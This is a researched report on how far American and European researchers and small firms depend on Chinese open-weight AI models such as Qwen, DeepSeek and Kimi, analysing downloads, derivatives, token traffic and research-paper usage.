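# Western Reliance on Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and the Time Needed to Replace Them

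## What open-weight models are and why researchers and small companies use them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead sell access to most of their models over the internet, and customers can send requests and get answers but can't download the model. Many university groups and small companies in the United States and Europe build on open-weight models, and most of the leading open-weight models since 2025 have come from China. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in downloads, and politicians in Washington are debating whether to restrict the Chinese models.

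A university group or ten-person company that has built its work on a Chinese model depends on that model only if no available replacement does the job at an acceptable cost in the time the user has. A substitute is a Western open-weight model that can do the same job. If none exists yet, somebody has to build one, and users then have to move to it. The lead time is the build time, from a funded decision until the release of the weights, plus the uptake time, from the release until a substantial share of the intended users work with the model.

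### How the models work

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters or weights, over trillions of tokens until the predictions are good. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model is a file that anyone with the right machine can copy and run.

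Developers train models in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Instruction tuning then trains it further on examples of requests and good answers. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in both pretrained and instruction-tuned forms, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on the main Chinese model families (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). A base model is the model someone starts from when doing further training. It is usually the pretrained version, but it can be a finished product. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training.

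Fine-tuning produces a derivative of a model by training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose, such as a firm's own contracts or text in a language the original handles badly. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek, another Chinese startup, distilled its R1 model into smaller ones of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The Llama versions therefore combine an American base model with training on a Chinese model's outputs. Because distillation needs only outputs, closed models can be distilled too. Chan and O'Brien (2026) report in *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models come from* that the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July 2026 of covertly using Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. Beijing rejects accusations of illicit distillation as groundless.

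Most of the largest open models have a mixture-of-experts design. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* model card, but only 104 billion of them, under 4%, are active for any given token. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation the model needs, and therefore its speed and running cost. Its memory needs depend on the total number of parameters, because the next token may need any of the experts.

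Memory limits which models a small user can run. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes. Holding them requires about twenty data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At four bits per parameter it needs about 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming card can hold. A laboratory with a few graphics cards can run and fine-tune models the size of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but has to rent models the size of Kimi K3.

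A substitute for one of these models therefore usually can't replace the other. Models are best compared within a size class, a range of parameter counts in which models are alternatives for the same hardware and uses. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis separates the classes at 4, 40 and 150 billion parameters.

### Three ways of using a Chinese model

A user can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, or go through an inference host, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. Nvidia, for example, offers Kimi K3 as a trial service, and ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers of that model in early October 2026. The third option is the Chinese developer's own app or API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests).

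Using a Chinese model sends data to China if the user goes through the developer's own service, but not if the model runs on the user's own hardware or with a Western host. Running a model means doing arithmetic with a file of weights, which requires no connection to whoever trained it. The user's text only has to reach the machine that holds the file. If that machine is in a university basement or a host's data centre in Virginia, the text stays there. If the user opens DeepSeek's app, the text goes to a machine that DeepSeek controls. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that the data may then physically travel to China, where the government or a competitor could get hold of it. They consider the risk much smaller with local use or a trusted provider. A Western company that rents an open model from a Chinese cloud faces the same risk as if it used the developer's own service.

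Moonshot's download page for Kimi K3 gives instructions for loading the model with a popular programming library. The instructions turn on a setting that lets code packaged with the model run on the user's machine. Unlike the weights, this code can open a network connection, so a careful user reads it first or keeps the machine offline. Running the model locally also doesn't remove any censorship or security weakness that training left in the weights, although Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system.

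The three ways also differ in who can cut off access to the model. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker does, but a service may not. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot released the weights later that month, which let other companies host the model.

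The Kimi K3 licence from Moonshot AI lets anyone use, modify and fine-tune the model free of charge, but a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. The technology blog Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The ten-person company doesn't need an agreement, because internal use is exempt. Products that embed the model in particular features are also exempt until they reach 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, at which point they must display the name "Kimi K3". But if the company rents the model from a large host, its access depends on an agreement between that host and Moonshot.

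### Who makes them

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release strong open-weight models. Four matter most for Western users.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, the broadest family; the Qwen3 generation of April 2025 included eight language models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which still funds it. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model for step-by-step reasoning, and previewed its V4 generation in April 2026. Moonshot AI, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, designs its Kimi models for coding and for agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. It released the weights of its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-out of Tsinghua University in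 Beijing. It makes the general-purpose GLM models and released GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

Meta was long the main Western supplier of open-weight models, and its Llama models were the usual starting point for research and products in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. Nathan Lambert follows the field closely in his newsletter, Interconnects, but he also campaigns for American investment in open models. Mistral, a French company, has released open weights since 2023 and announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, before releasing its weights. Google publishes the open-weight Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier.

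Nvidia, the chip maker, and Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, disclose more than the others. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard, places Nvidia's Nemotron partway along the spectrum of openness, since much but not all of its training data is public. Ai2's OLMo is fully open, which means the institute publishes the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). New American suppliers joined this autumn, including the startup Reflection with Beam and Amazon with Ergo (Lambert, *Podcast #21*, start of December 2026).

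### Why small users choose open weights

For many, the first reason is price. Curt Meinhold, founder of the digital-legacy company LilyList, told Chan and O'Brien that he increasingly prefers DeepSeek for finding sales leads and that most people do not need the strongest American models. He described paying cents per million output tokens instead of $30 to $50.

The price gap is narrower for top-of-the-range models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service, half the price of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). (A million tokens is roughly 1,500 pages of text.) OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, also closed, costs the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

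Token prices also don't reliably predict the total cost, because some models use far more tokens than others to finish the same job. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, the model produced 150 million output tokens on the firm's set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million, and cost $2.11 per task. Opus 5.5 still cost 2.8 times as much per task, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026) in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. But on a July test of long office assignments, the earlier Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Users who want a Western host pay whatever that host charges, and those who run a model on their own hardware pay for machines and electricity instead of tokens.

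Open-weight models also give users more control. The supplier of a closed model can alter it, retire it or raise its price, and a government can cut off access to it. In mid-2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks. The interruption would not have affected anyone running downloaded weights. Open weights also let a company keep confidential material on its own machines, which for some uses is reason enough to choose them, whatever the price.

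Researchers and companies also use open-weight models because they are free to modify them. Some closed suppliers sell a fine-tuning service within limits they set, whereas anyone who holds the weights can retrain any part of the model, remove parts, or inspect its internal workings as it runs. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* (2025), the manifesto of Lambert's campaign, calls fine-tuning central to academic research and important for businesses with particular needs.

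Researchers also use open-weight models because they make experiments easier to reproduce. Other groups can test the same model file years later, while an experiment on a closed service may be impossible to repeat once the supplier updates or withdraws the model. Open weights alone do not allow every check, however. Without the training data, nobody outside the developer can check, for instance, whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Researchers need a fully open model for that, and none of the four Chinese families is fully open.

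### Why so many chose Chinese ones

These reasons aren't specific to Chinese models, and until 2024 people mostly chose Llama for the same reasons. Meta had won researchers over partly by offering a range of sizes. The first LLaMA models had 7 to 65 billion parameters and fitted popular graphics cards, so they became default choices. Alibaba extended this approach with Qwen models for everything from phones to server clusters. A research group can develop a method on a small Qwen model and then test whether it works on a larger one without changing its tools.

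Permissive licences also encouraged companies to use Chinese models. Meta attached its own restrictive terms to Llama, and a company might need legal advice to find out whether its product complied. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, while DeepSeek released R1 and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence. Both are standard software licences that permit almost any use and that most developers already know, which matters to a company with no lawyer. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are more restrictive, though mainly for companies that host the model.

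The Chinese companies also kept releasing new models. Lambert's lecture includes a timeline of key open-weight models with eight entries for 2023 and 2024, six from Meta or Mistral and two from DeepSeek. It has ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026, and all except OpenAI's gpt-oss are Chinese. Lambert chose the entries himself, but the shift is too large to be explained by his preferences.

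Chinese open models also moved ahead of American ones in quality. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories above the best American open model in December 2025. They caution that developers can game such rankings, and they doubt that rank alone explains adoption. Users took up DeepSeek's V3 and R1, though neither was the best model for every purpose, because both were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. The current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes closer to the top. Willison reported that at its launch in October 2026 it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. A Western substitute would have to be good enough for the user's job, in the right size class and available on terms a small company can accept, but it would not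 have to be the best model.

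## What download, derivative and traffic counts show

Most figures on the use of Chinese open-weight models come from the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, where most developers of open-weight models publish their weights. The Hub shows how often users have downloaded each model and which other models people have made from it. OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to models on many hosts, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. Chinese models lead American ones by a wide margin on all three measures. But the headline figures classify models by where the maker has its headquarters, so a download of Qwen counts as Chinese wherever the user is.

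### Downloads

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted downloads of about 1,500 language models, using data they first gathered for Lambert's campaign for American open models. They included only models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text, which leaves out image generators and embedding models (these turn text into lists of numbers for use in search). Their data count every request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program, so a program that fetches the same model every morning adds a download each day.

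| Maker's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Share of the downloads added in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1,150 million | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 6% |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. The date is less certain than the trend because Lambert and Brand changed their method at about the same time. Up to 10 July 2025, they used historical data that Hugging Face had supplied for six large developers, and they removed unusual spikes. From August 2025, they added their own daily readings of the public counters and left spikes in. This change may have shifted the crossover date slightly, but it is unlikely to explain a lead that grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million by March 2026. Lambert and Brand also mention a total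 of more than 3 billion downloads for the models they track, but their regional figures total 2.04 billion, and they do not explain the difference.

The Chinese lead in downloads depends on Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million by March 2026, or 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

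That lead has since grown. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, published on 14 August, recorded 2,045 million Qwen downloads so far in 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. It recorded 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). These figures don't update the American total, since they leave out Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

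The evidence for September 2026 is weaker. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article on the machine-written news site The Stochastic Parrot, put Qwen at 51% of language-model downloads on the Hub, up from 29% a year earlier, and Meta at just under 5%. It credited each download to the maker of the original model, so a hobbyist's compressed copy of a Qwen model counted for Qwen. Its numbers imply about 450 million Qwen downloads that month, 38% of them from accounts other than Alibaba's. The remaining 280 million or so, from Alibaba's own pages, is close to the monthly average of 290 million in Hugging Face's summer count. This makes the estimate plausible, and the share for all Chinese developers would be higher than 51%.

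### What inflates and deflates the counts

Software downloads many models that nobody then uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of OPT-125M, a tiny and long outdated Meta model. Automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download it repeatedly. Lambert and Brand write that developers may also test their software on one small model of a new design as a stand-in for all the larger models built the same way. Qwen models of many sizes share the same design, so this practice probably raises the download counts of the smallest ones.

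The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, three quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* treats such numbers as a sign of real adoption, because software in daily use may fetch its model every time it starts. Some of these automated downloads surely do come from working products, but the count does not separate them from downloads by test scripts.

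AI agents are a newer source of automated traffic. Hugging Face introduced a way to identify their requests in April 2026 and notes in the resulting dataset, *agent usage*, that total agent traffic is growing. Some of this year's growth in downloads may come from coding agents that try out models on their own. In the Hugging Face forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a developer also reported unexplained drops in all-time download totals from one day to the next.

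Qwen's lead in particular seems to depend heavily on repeat downloads. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. In August 2025, DeepSeek's own pages had 9.6% of all downloads of models less than a year old, and Qwen's had 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's raw counts, Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek. The two studies cover different periods and models, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with many people downloading DeepSeek's R1 once, out of curiosity or for a project, while scripts repeatedly downloaded small Qwen models.

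Small models also account for most downloads. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of all downloads, and those with 7 to 9 billion for a third. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, as many as all the models from Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models' share is even larger in Hugging Face's summer count, which includes embedding models and other small tools. Among models that declare a size, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research.

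The skew of download counts toward small models only partly distorts a study of university groups and ten-person companies, since those are the models they can run. The counts are much less useful for the largest models. An inference host may download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. Cloud companies also keep their own copies of popular models, and the Hub doesn't count their customers' use. Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot in the first seven months of 2026, but that doesn't mean it had 55 times as many users.

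These counts all exclude ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. Including it would raise the Chinese total but probably reveal little about Western users, because developers in China presumably account for most of its traffic.

### Why published figures differ

Articles about open models put the Chinese share of downloads at 17%, 41% or 44%, often citing Hugging Face as the source. Lambert and Brand's totals give a share of 56%. These figures come from different ways of counting.

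The 17% comes from Longpre and colleagues, who studied 851,000 models of every type, including image generators and embedding models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They removed repeat downloads by the same user on the same day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, to keep outdated models such as OPT-125M from dominating the results. For models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%.

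Both shares are low because more than half of those downloads were of models from uploaders not assigned to a country. Individuals accounted for 33.8% and international or online communities for 23.8%. The largest single uploader was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for a desktop program, so these two categories include many downloads of Chinese and American models. Excluding both categories raises the Chinese share to 40% and the American share to 37%. In some of their other analyses, Longpre and colleagues instead credit each copy to the maker of its base model.

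Reporters also credited the 44% to Longpre and colleagues. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* listed 2.7 billion downloads for China, 44.2% of the total, and 1.7 billion for the United States. But Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads for all countries over five years. The larger figures almost certainly come from the live dashboard they published with the paper, which uses the Hub's public counters. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* confirms that these counters can count the same user more than once, and that publishers pay extra for counts of unique downloaders. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the same dashboard in December 2025 and found that China's share was over 45%.

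The 41% Chinese share comes from Hugging Face's spring report on the Hub, published in March 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the US share as 36.5%. Hugging Face does not define the measure. The two shares leave less than a quarter for everyone else, but the report attributes about half of all-time downloads to individuals and groups without a clear location. Hugging Face may have left those uploaders out, or it may have counted repeat downloads, as the dashboard does. Either choice would be enough to raise the Chinese share from 17% to around 40%.

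| Chinese share | Source | Models counted | Period | Repeat downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Longpre and colleagues | All types, under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | At most one per user per day |
| 41% | Hugging Face, spring report | All types | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated |
| 44% | The Decoder | Popular new models of all types | 2025 | Probably all counted |
| 56% | Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | All counted |

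Lambert and Brand's share is the highest partly because they leave out old American embedding models, which people still download in very large numbers, and partly because their list has no category for uploaders without a country. Their scope is the right one for a question about language models, but Longpre and colleagues have a better counting method.

Qwen's two download totals also measure different things. Lambert and Brand's 942 million covers the language models on their list from November 2023 to the end of February 2026. Hugging Face's 2,045 million covers only the first seven months of 2026, but apparently includes nearly everything Alibaba publishes under the Qwen name, since counting every repository raises the total only to 2,061 million. Growth probably explains much of the remaining difference. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen's monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in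 December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Hugging Face's total averages about 290 million a month from January to July, which would continue that climb.

Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in an emailed statement in August, nearly 50% more than Hugging Face recorded. The company may have included downloads from ModelScope or other channels, but neither Rai nor TNW reports how it calculated the number.

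Download counts differ even for a single American model family. Praas and colleagues found more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all Llama models since November 2023. The gap could come from copies on other people's accounts or from the spikes that Lambert and Brand removed from the older data. Differences of this size make small changes in any country's share meaningless, but all of these counts support the finding that Chinese developers moved ahead in 2025.

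### Derivatives

Making a derivative of a model takes more work than downloading it, so derivatives are better evidence that people are building on the model. People who upload an adapted model to the Hub can tag it with the name of its base model. Lambert and Brand counted these tags. They included only derivatives that had more than five downloads and whose base model was on their list. They excluded copies that had merely been converted to a format for running on personal computers.

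By this measure, the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell to 4% from 58% in January 2024, when many people were adapting Mistral's early models. Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives, nearly all of the Chinese share, while Meta's Llama still had 11%.

The 70% figure covers one month, which may have been unusual because of the Qwen3.5 release. For May 2025 to March 2026 as a whole, Lambert and Brand more cautiously describe Qwen's share as 40% or more and growing slowly. Monthly figures can also be badly wrong, as in June 2024, when Qwen's share jumped mostly because of spam uploads that got past the five-download filter.

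More recent data cover companies instead of countries. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the Hub held 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Users added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026. This steady rate matters more than the total because it suggests that people use Qwen routinely, instead of just trying out each new release.

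But Google and Meta together still had about 141,000 derivatives, almost as many as Qwen. That looks quite different from the 70% Chinese share, mainly because a cumulative total includes everything people made from Llama in 2023 and 2024. Hugging Face also appears to count more kinds of derivative than Lambert and Brand do. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for personal computers, all but 54 of them from outside Alibaba. If Qwen's total of 151,448 includes these conversions, nearly a fifth of its derivatives are repackaged copies with no new training.

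Alibaba's own count of Qwen derivatives is again higher, at more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 113,000 in its spring report, or more than 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Alibaba may have used a similarly loose definition.

None of these counts includes private work. A firm that fine-tunes a Qwen model on its own contracts usually has good reasons not to publish the result. Public derivatives come from people who want to share their work, such as researchers, hobbyists and companies promoting their tools, so the figures represent academic users better than commercial ones. They also count a student's weekend experiment the same as a model that a thousand people rely on, as long as each has more than five downloads.

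### Tokens served through OpenRouter

Token counts measure use more directly than download counts, because a downloaded model may never be run. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. The Chinese share of this traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months up to January 2026. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi had 27.2%, while Meta had fallen to zero from 37.4% a year earlier.

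Llama's zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten; people may still have been using Llama models that ranked lower. Counting only the top ten also understates use of any company whose customers spread their use over many models, as Qwen's probably do. This may help explain why Qwen dominates downloads but trails DeepSeek on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand argue that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads, which is true of the national trend, but comparisons between companies depend heavily on the measure used.

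The 72.7% also excludes closed models. Open models handled about a third of all OpenRouter tokens in late 2025, according to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, a summary of a Mozilla report. If the Chinese share of the top ten held for all open models, Chinese models processed roughly a quarter of all OpenRouter tokens that winter.

Chinese models have gained ground since January. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that in July 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter, open or closed, were all Chinese. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. The ranking gives no percentage, so it can't replace the January figure. But it shows that Chinese models ranked above closed American ones on this service, which is a stronger result than leading among open models.

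The overall share of open models is less clear. NeuronFeed reports that open models now process a majority of OpenRouter's tokens. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report*, which summarizes the same report, puts the share at a third. The lower figure may be from late 2025, since a majority fits the July ranking much better.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its range of models and its customer base are limited. They also found that its figures over-represent models that customers can't easily get through another service. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy it directly from the maker, while someone comparing several cheap open models has more reason to go through OpenRouter. 龙 reports that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026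 on Vercel, an American platform for building and hosting websites. Vercel counts requests and OpenRouter counts tokens, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But even if all those open models had been Chinese, their share would have been far below the one OpenRouter's July ranking suggests.

Token counts also give more weight to heavy users. A coding agent that works through a large program overnight can process more text than hundreds of people asking a chatbot short questions, so a few customers running such agents can push a model up the ranking. OpenRouter's counts are still the most direct of the three kinds of evidence about small companies that rent their models, but they provide almost no evidence about a laboratory that runs Qwen on its own graphics cards.

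### Where the users are

Hugging Face says in its spring report that models are typically used most in the regions where they are developed, partly because developers choose models that handle their own language well. If so, Chinese models have a smaller share among American and European users than worldwide.

How far the share outside China falls below 41% depends on how many of the Hub's downloads come from China. If a third of them do, and 80% of those are of Chinese models, the share in the rest of the world would be only about 21%. If China accounts for a tenth of downloads, with the same 80% going to Chinese models, the share elsewhere would be 37%. These examples are hypothetical, but the gap between them shows that the 41% alone is a poor measure of Western use. The rest of the world also includes non-Western countries. Rai notes that Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its cloud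 service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa.

One study sorts users by country. Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans of RAND, an American research institute, tracked monthly visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services between April 2024 and May 2025. Conversable Economist's *US China competition for AI markets* (2026) describes the study's design and its main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge: web traffic misses any organisation that downloads an open model and runs it itself. The study therefore counts visitors to DeepSeek's chatbot but not the researchers and companies that build on DeepSeek's weights. Its data also end two months before Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads.

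Derivatives offer a more promising way to find Western users, because each one carries the name of the account that published it. According to The AI Wire's summary of the summer report, most of the models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released on the Hub in 2026 were built on Chinese models. This is direct evidence of Western use among the largest models, where download counts are least informative. However, AMD and Nvidia published more new open models than anyone else, over 200 each, partly to demonstrate their chips. Many of the large American releases are probably Chinese models that a chip maker has compressed or adjusted to run well on its own hardware. They show that American companies expect their customers to want Chinese models, but they do not show that those customers need them.

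## How many research papers use Chinese models

Papers are better evidence of academic use than anything on the Hub, because authors normally name their institutions and the models they ran. In the first half of 2026, nearly half of all scientific papers that used a language model used Qwen, but much of that research came from China. Among papers from elsewhere that used a single family of models, only about one in ten used a Chinese open-weight one. Some fields, especially reinforcement learning, probably rely on Qwen far more heavily, but the evidence for this is individual examples rather than counts.

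### Separating use from mention

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21.3 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Dunivin, a social scientist at the University of Stuttgart, took the articles from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus in July 2026. The first search, for 98 model families, found possible matches in 339,787 papers.

Many of the matches had nothing to do with language models. "Solar" nearly always refers to solar energy rather than the model SOLAR, and Gemini, Falcon and Llama all have other meanings. Dunivin trained a small language model to classify ambiguous names using the surrounding text. Removing the false matches left 220,844 papers.

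A second classifier removed passages in which the authors only mentioned a model or described someone else's work with it, which left 178,531 papers. This step matters because almost every paper on language models discusses some that its authors never ran. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), an analysis of half a million papers, likewise warns that measuring use with the wrong indicator gives distorted results.

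The third classifier removed statements in which authors disclose their use of AI tools. Most of these statements are about help with writing. Dunivin checked 150 of them by hand, and only 9% described a model that was part of the research. After this step 167,451 papers remained, of which 157,446 appeared between January 2023 and June 2026.

The classifiers were right 92% of the time about a name's meaning, 89% about use and 98% about disclosure statements. These rates measure agreement with the labels Dunivin trained them on, and people did not write most of those labels. For the first two classifiers DeepSeek's V4-Flash model labelled 1,500 passages each, after matching human coders on 95% and 92% of a test set of 150. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones. But Dunivin hid the name of the model in question from both classifiers, so they could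 not simply learn that popular families are usually in use. (A study from a German university that relies on DeepSeek for its labels is also a small example of Western use.)

A model family counts as used if a single passage in the paper passes every test, so a paper that discusses Qwen ten times without running it has ten chances of being counted by mistake. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) describes the same problem in a study of 62 models and corrects for it statistically. Without a correction, the number of families per paper is probably a little too high.

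### Papers with one family and papers with several

Dunivin divides the papers into those that use one family of models and those that use two or more. Single-family papers made up 40% of the total over the whole period, but their share fell from 55% in 2023 to 36% in 2026.

In single-family papers, researchers usually needed one tool for a task such as sorting medical records or coding interview answers. Medicine accounts for 12% of these papers and 7% of the multi-family ones. Multi-family papers more often compare models. For example, *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) tested 11 models on picking out relevant publications. Six had open weights, three of them Chinese (from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and three Western (from Google, Mistral and OpenAI). The researchers could still have made a comparison without the Chinese models,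 but it would have covered fewer models.

Single-family papers are therefore better evidence of reliance, although the division is crude. If researchers fine-tune a Qwen model and use GPT to grade the answers, their paper counts as multi-family, even though Qwen is the only model they build on.

The table shows the share of papers from January to June 2026 that used each model family. Of these papers, 16,125 used only one family and 29,000 used more than one. The shares in the last column add up to more than 100% because a paper that used several families is counted under each of them.

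| Model family | Maker | Single-family papers | Multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | OpenAI | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Across both kinds of paper, 57% used GPT, 48% used Qwen and 30% used Llama. Qwen's lead over Llama is much smaller in these papers than on the Hub, where Alibaba had nine times as many downloads as Meta in the first seven months of 2026. Some of the difference arises because papers appear months after the experiments, but automated downloads of small Qwen models probably explain much of it.

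The trend still favours Qwen. GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Researchers who moved away from GPT generally did not switch to Western open-weight models. Llama's share peaked at 58.7% of multi-family papers in 2024 and 12.0% of single-family papers in 2025, and has declined since. Mistral's share of multi-family papers fell from 20.6% to 12.1%. In 2026, 44% of single-family papers used an open-weight model, and about three fifths of those used a Chinese one, mostly Qwen.

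Kimi is nearly absent from research papers. Scientists tend to use small models, so the largest Chinese models matter less to them than to the companies that rent those models. According to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, the average model developers built in 2024 was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists adopted.

Papers published in early 2026 also provide little evidence about the newest models. Trišović found that models released in 2023 reached their peak in the scientific literature about 18 months later. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were less than a year old when Dunivin's data ended, and Dunivin expects use of both them and newer Kimi models to grow. Meta's Muse Spark Open came out too late to appear. The figures are therefore a fair record of what researchers chose in 2025, before the latest American releases.

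### Papers from outside China

To find out where the users work, Dunivin looked up the institutions of the first and last authors on each single-family paper. This identified a country for at least one of the two in 48,129 papers. Dunivin sorted these papers into three groups and estimated how often each group chose a Chinese open-weight family.

| Authors | Chinese open models, 2023 | Chinese open models, 2026 | Other open models, 2026 |
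|---|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No Chinese institution, but a Chinese name | 0.6% | 15.4% | about 18.5% |
| No link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% | 18.5% |

In 2026, 27.7% of papers in the group with no link to China used open-weight models, and the other 72% used a closed model. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 9.2% of the group's papers and other open-weight models for 18.5%. Chinese models therefore made up a third of the group's open-model use, compared with 71% at Chinese institutions.

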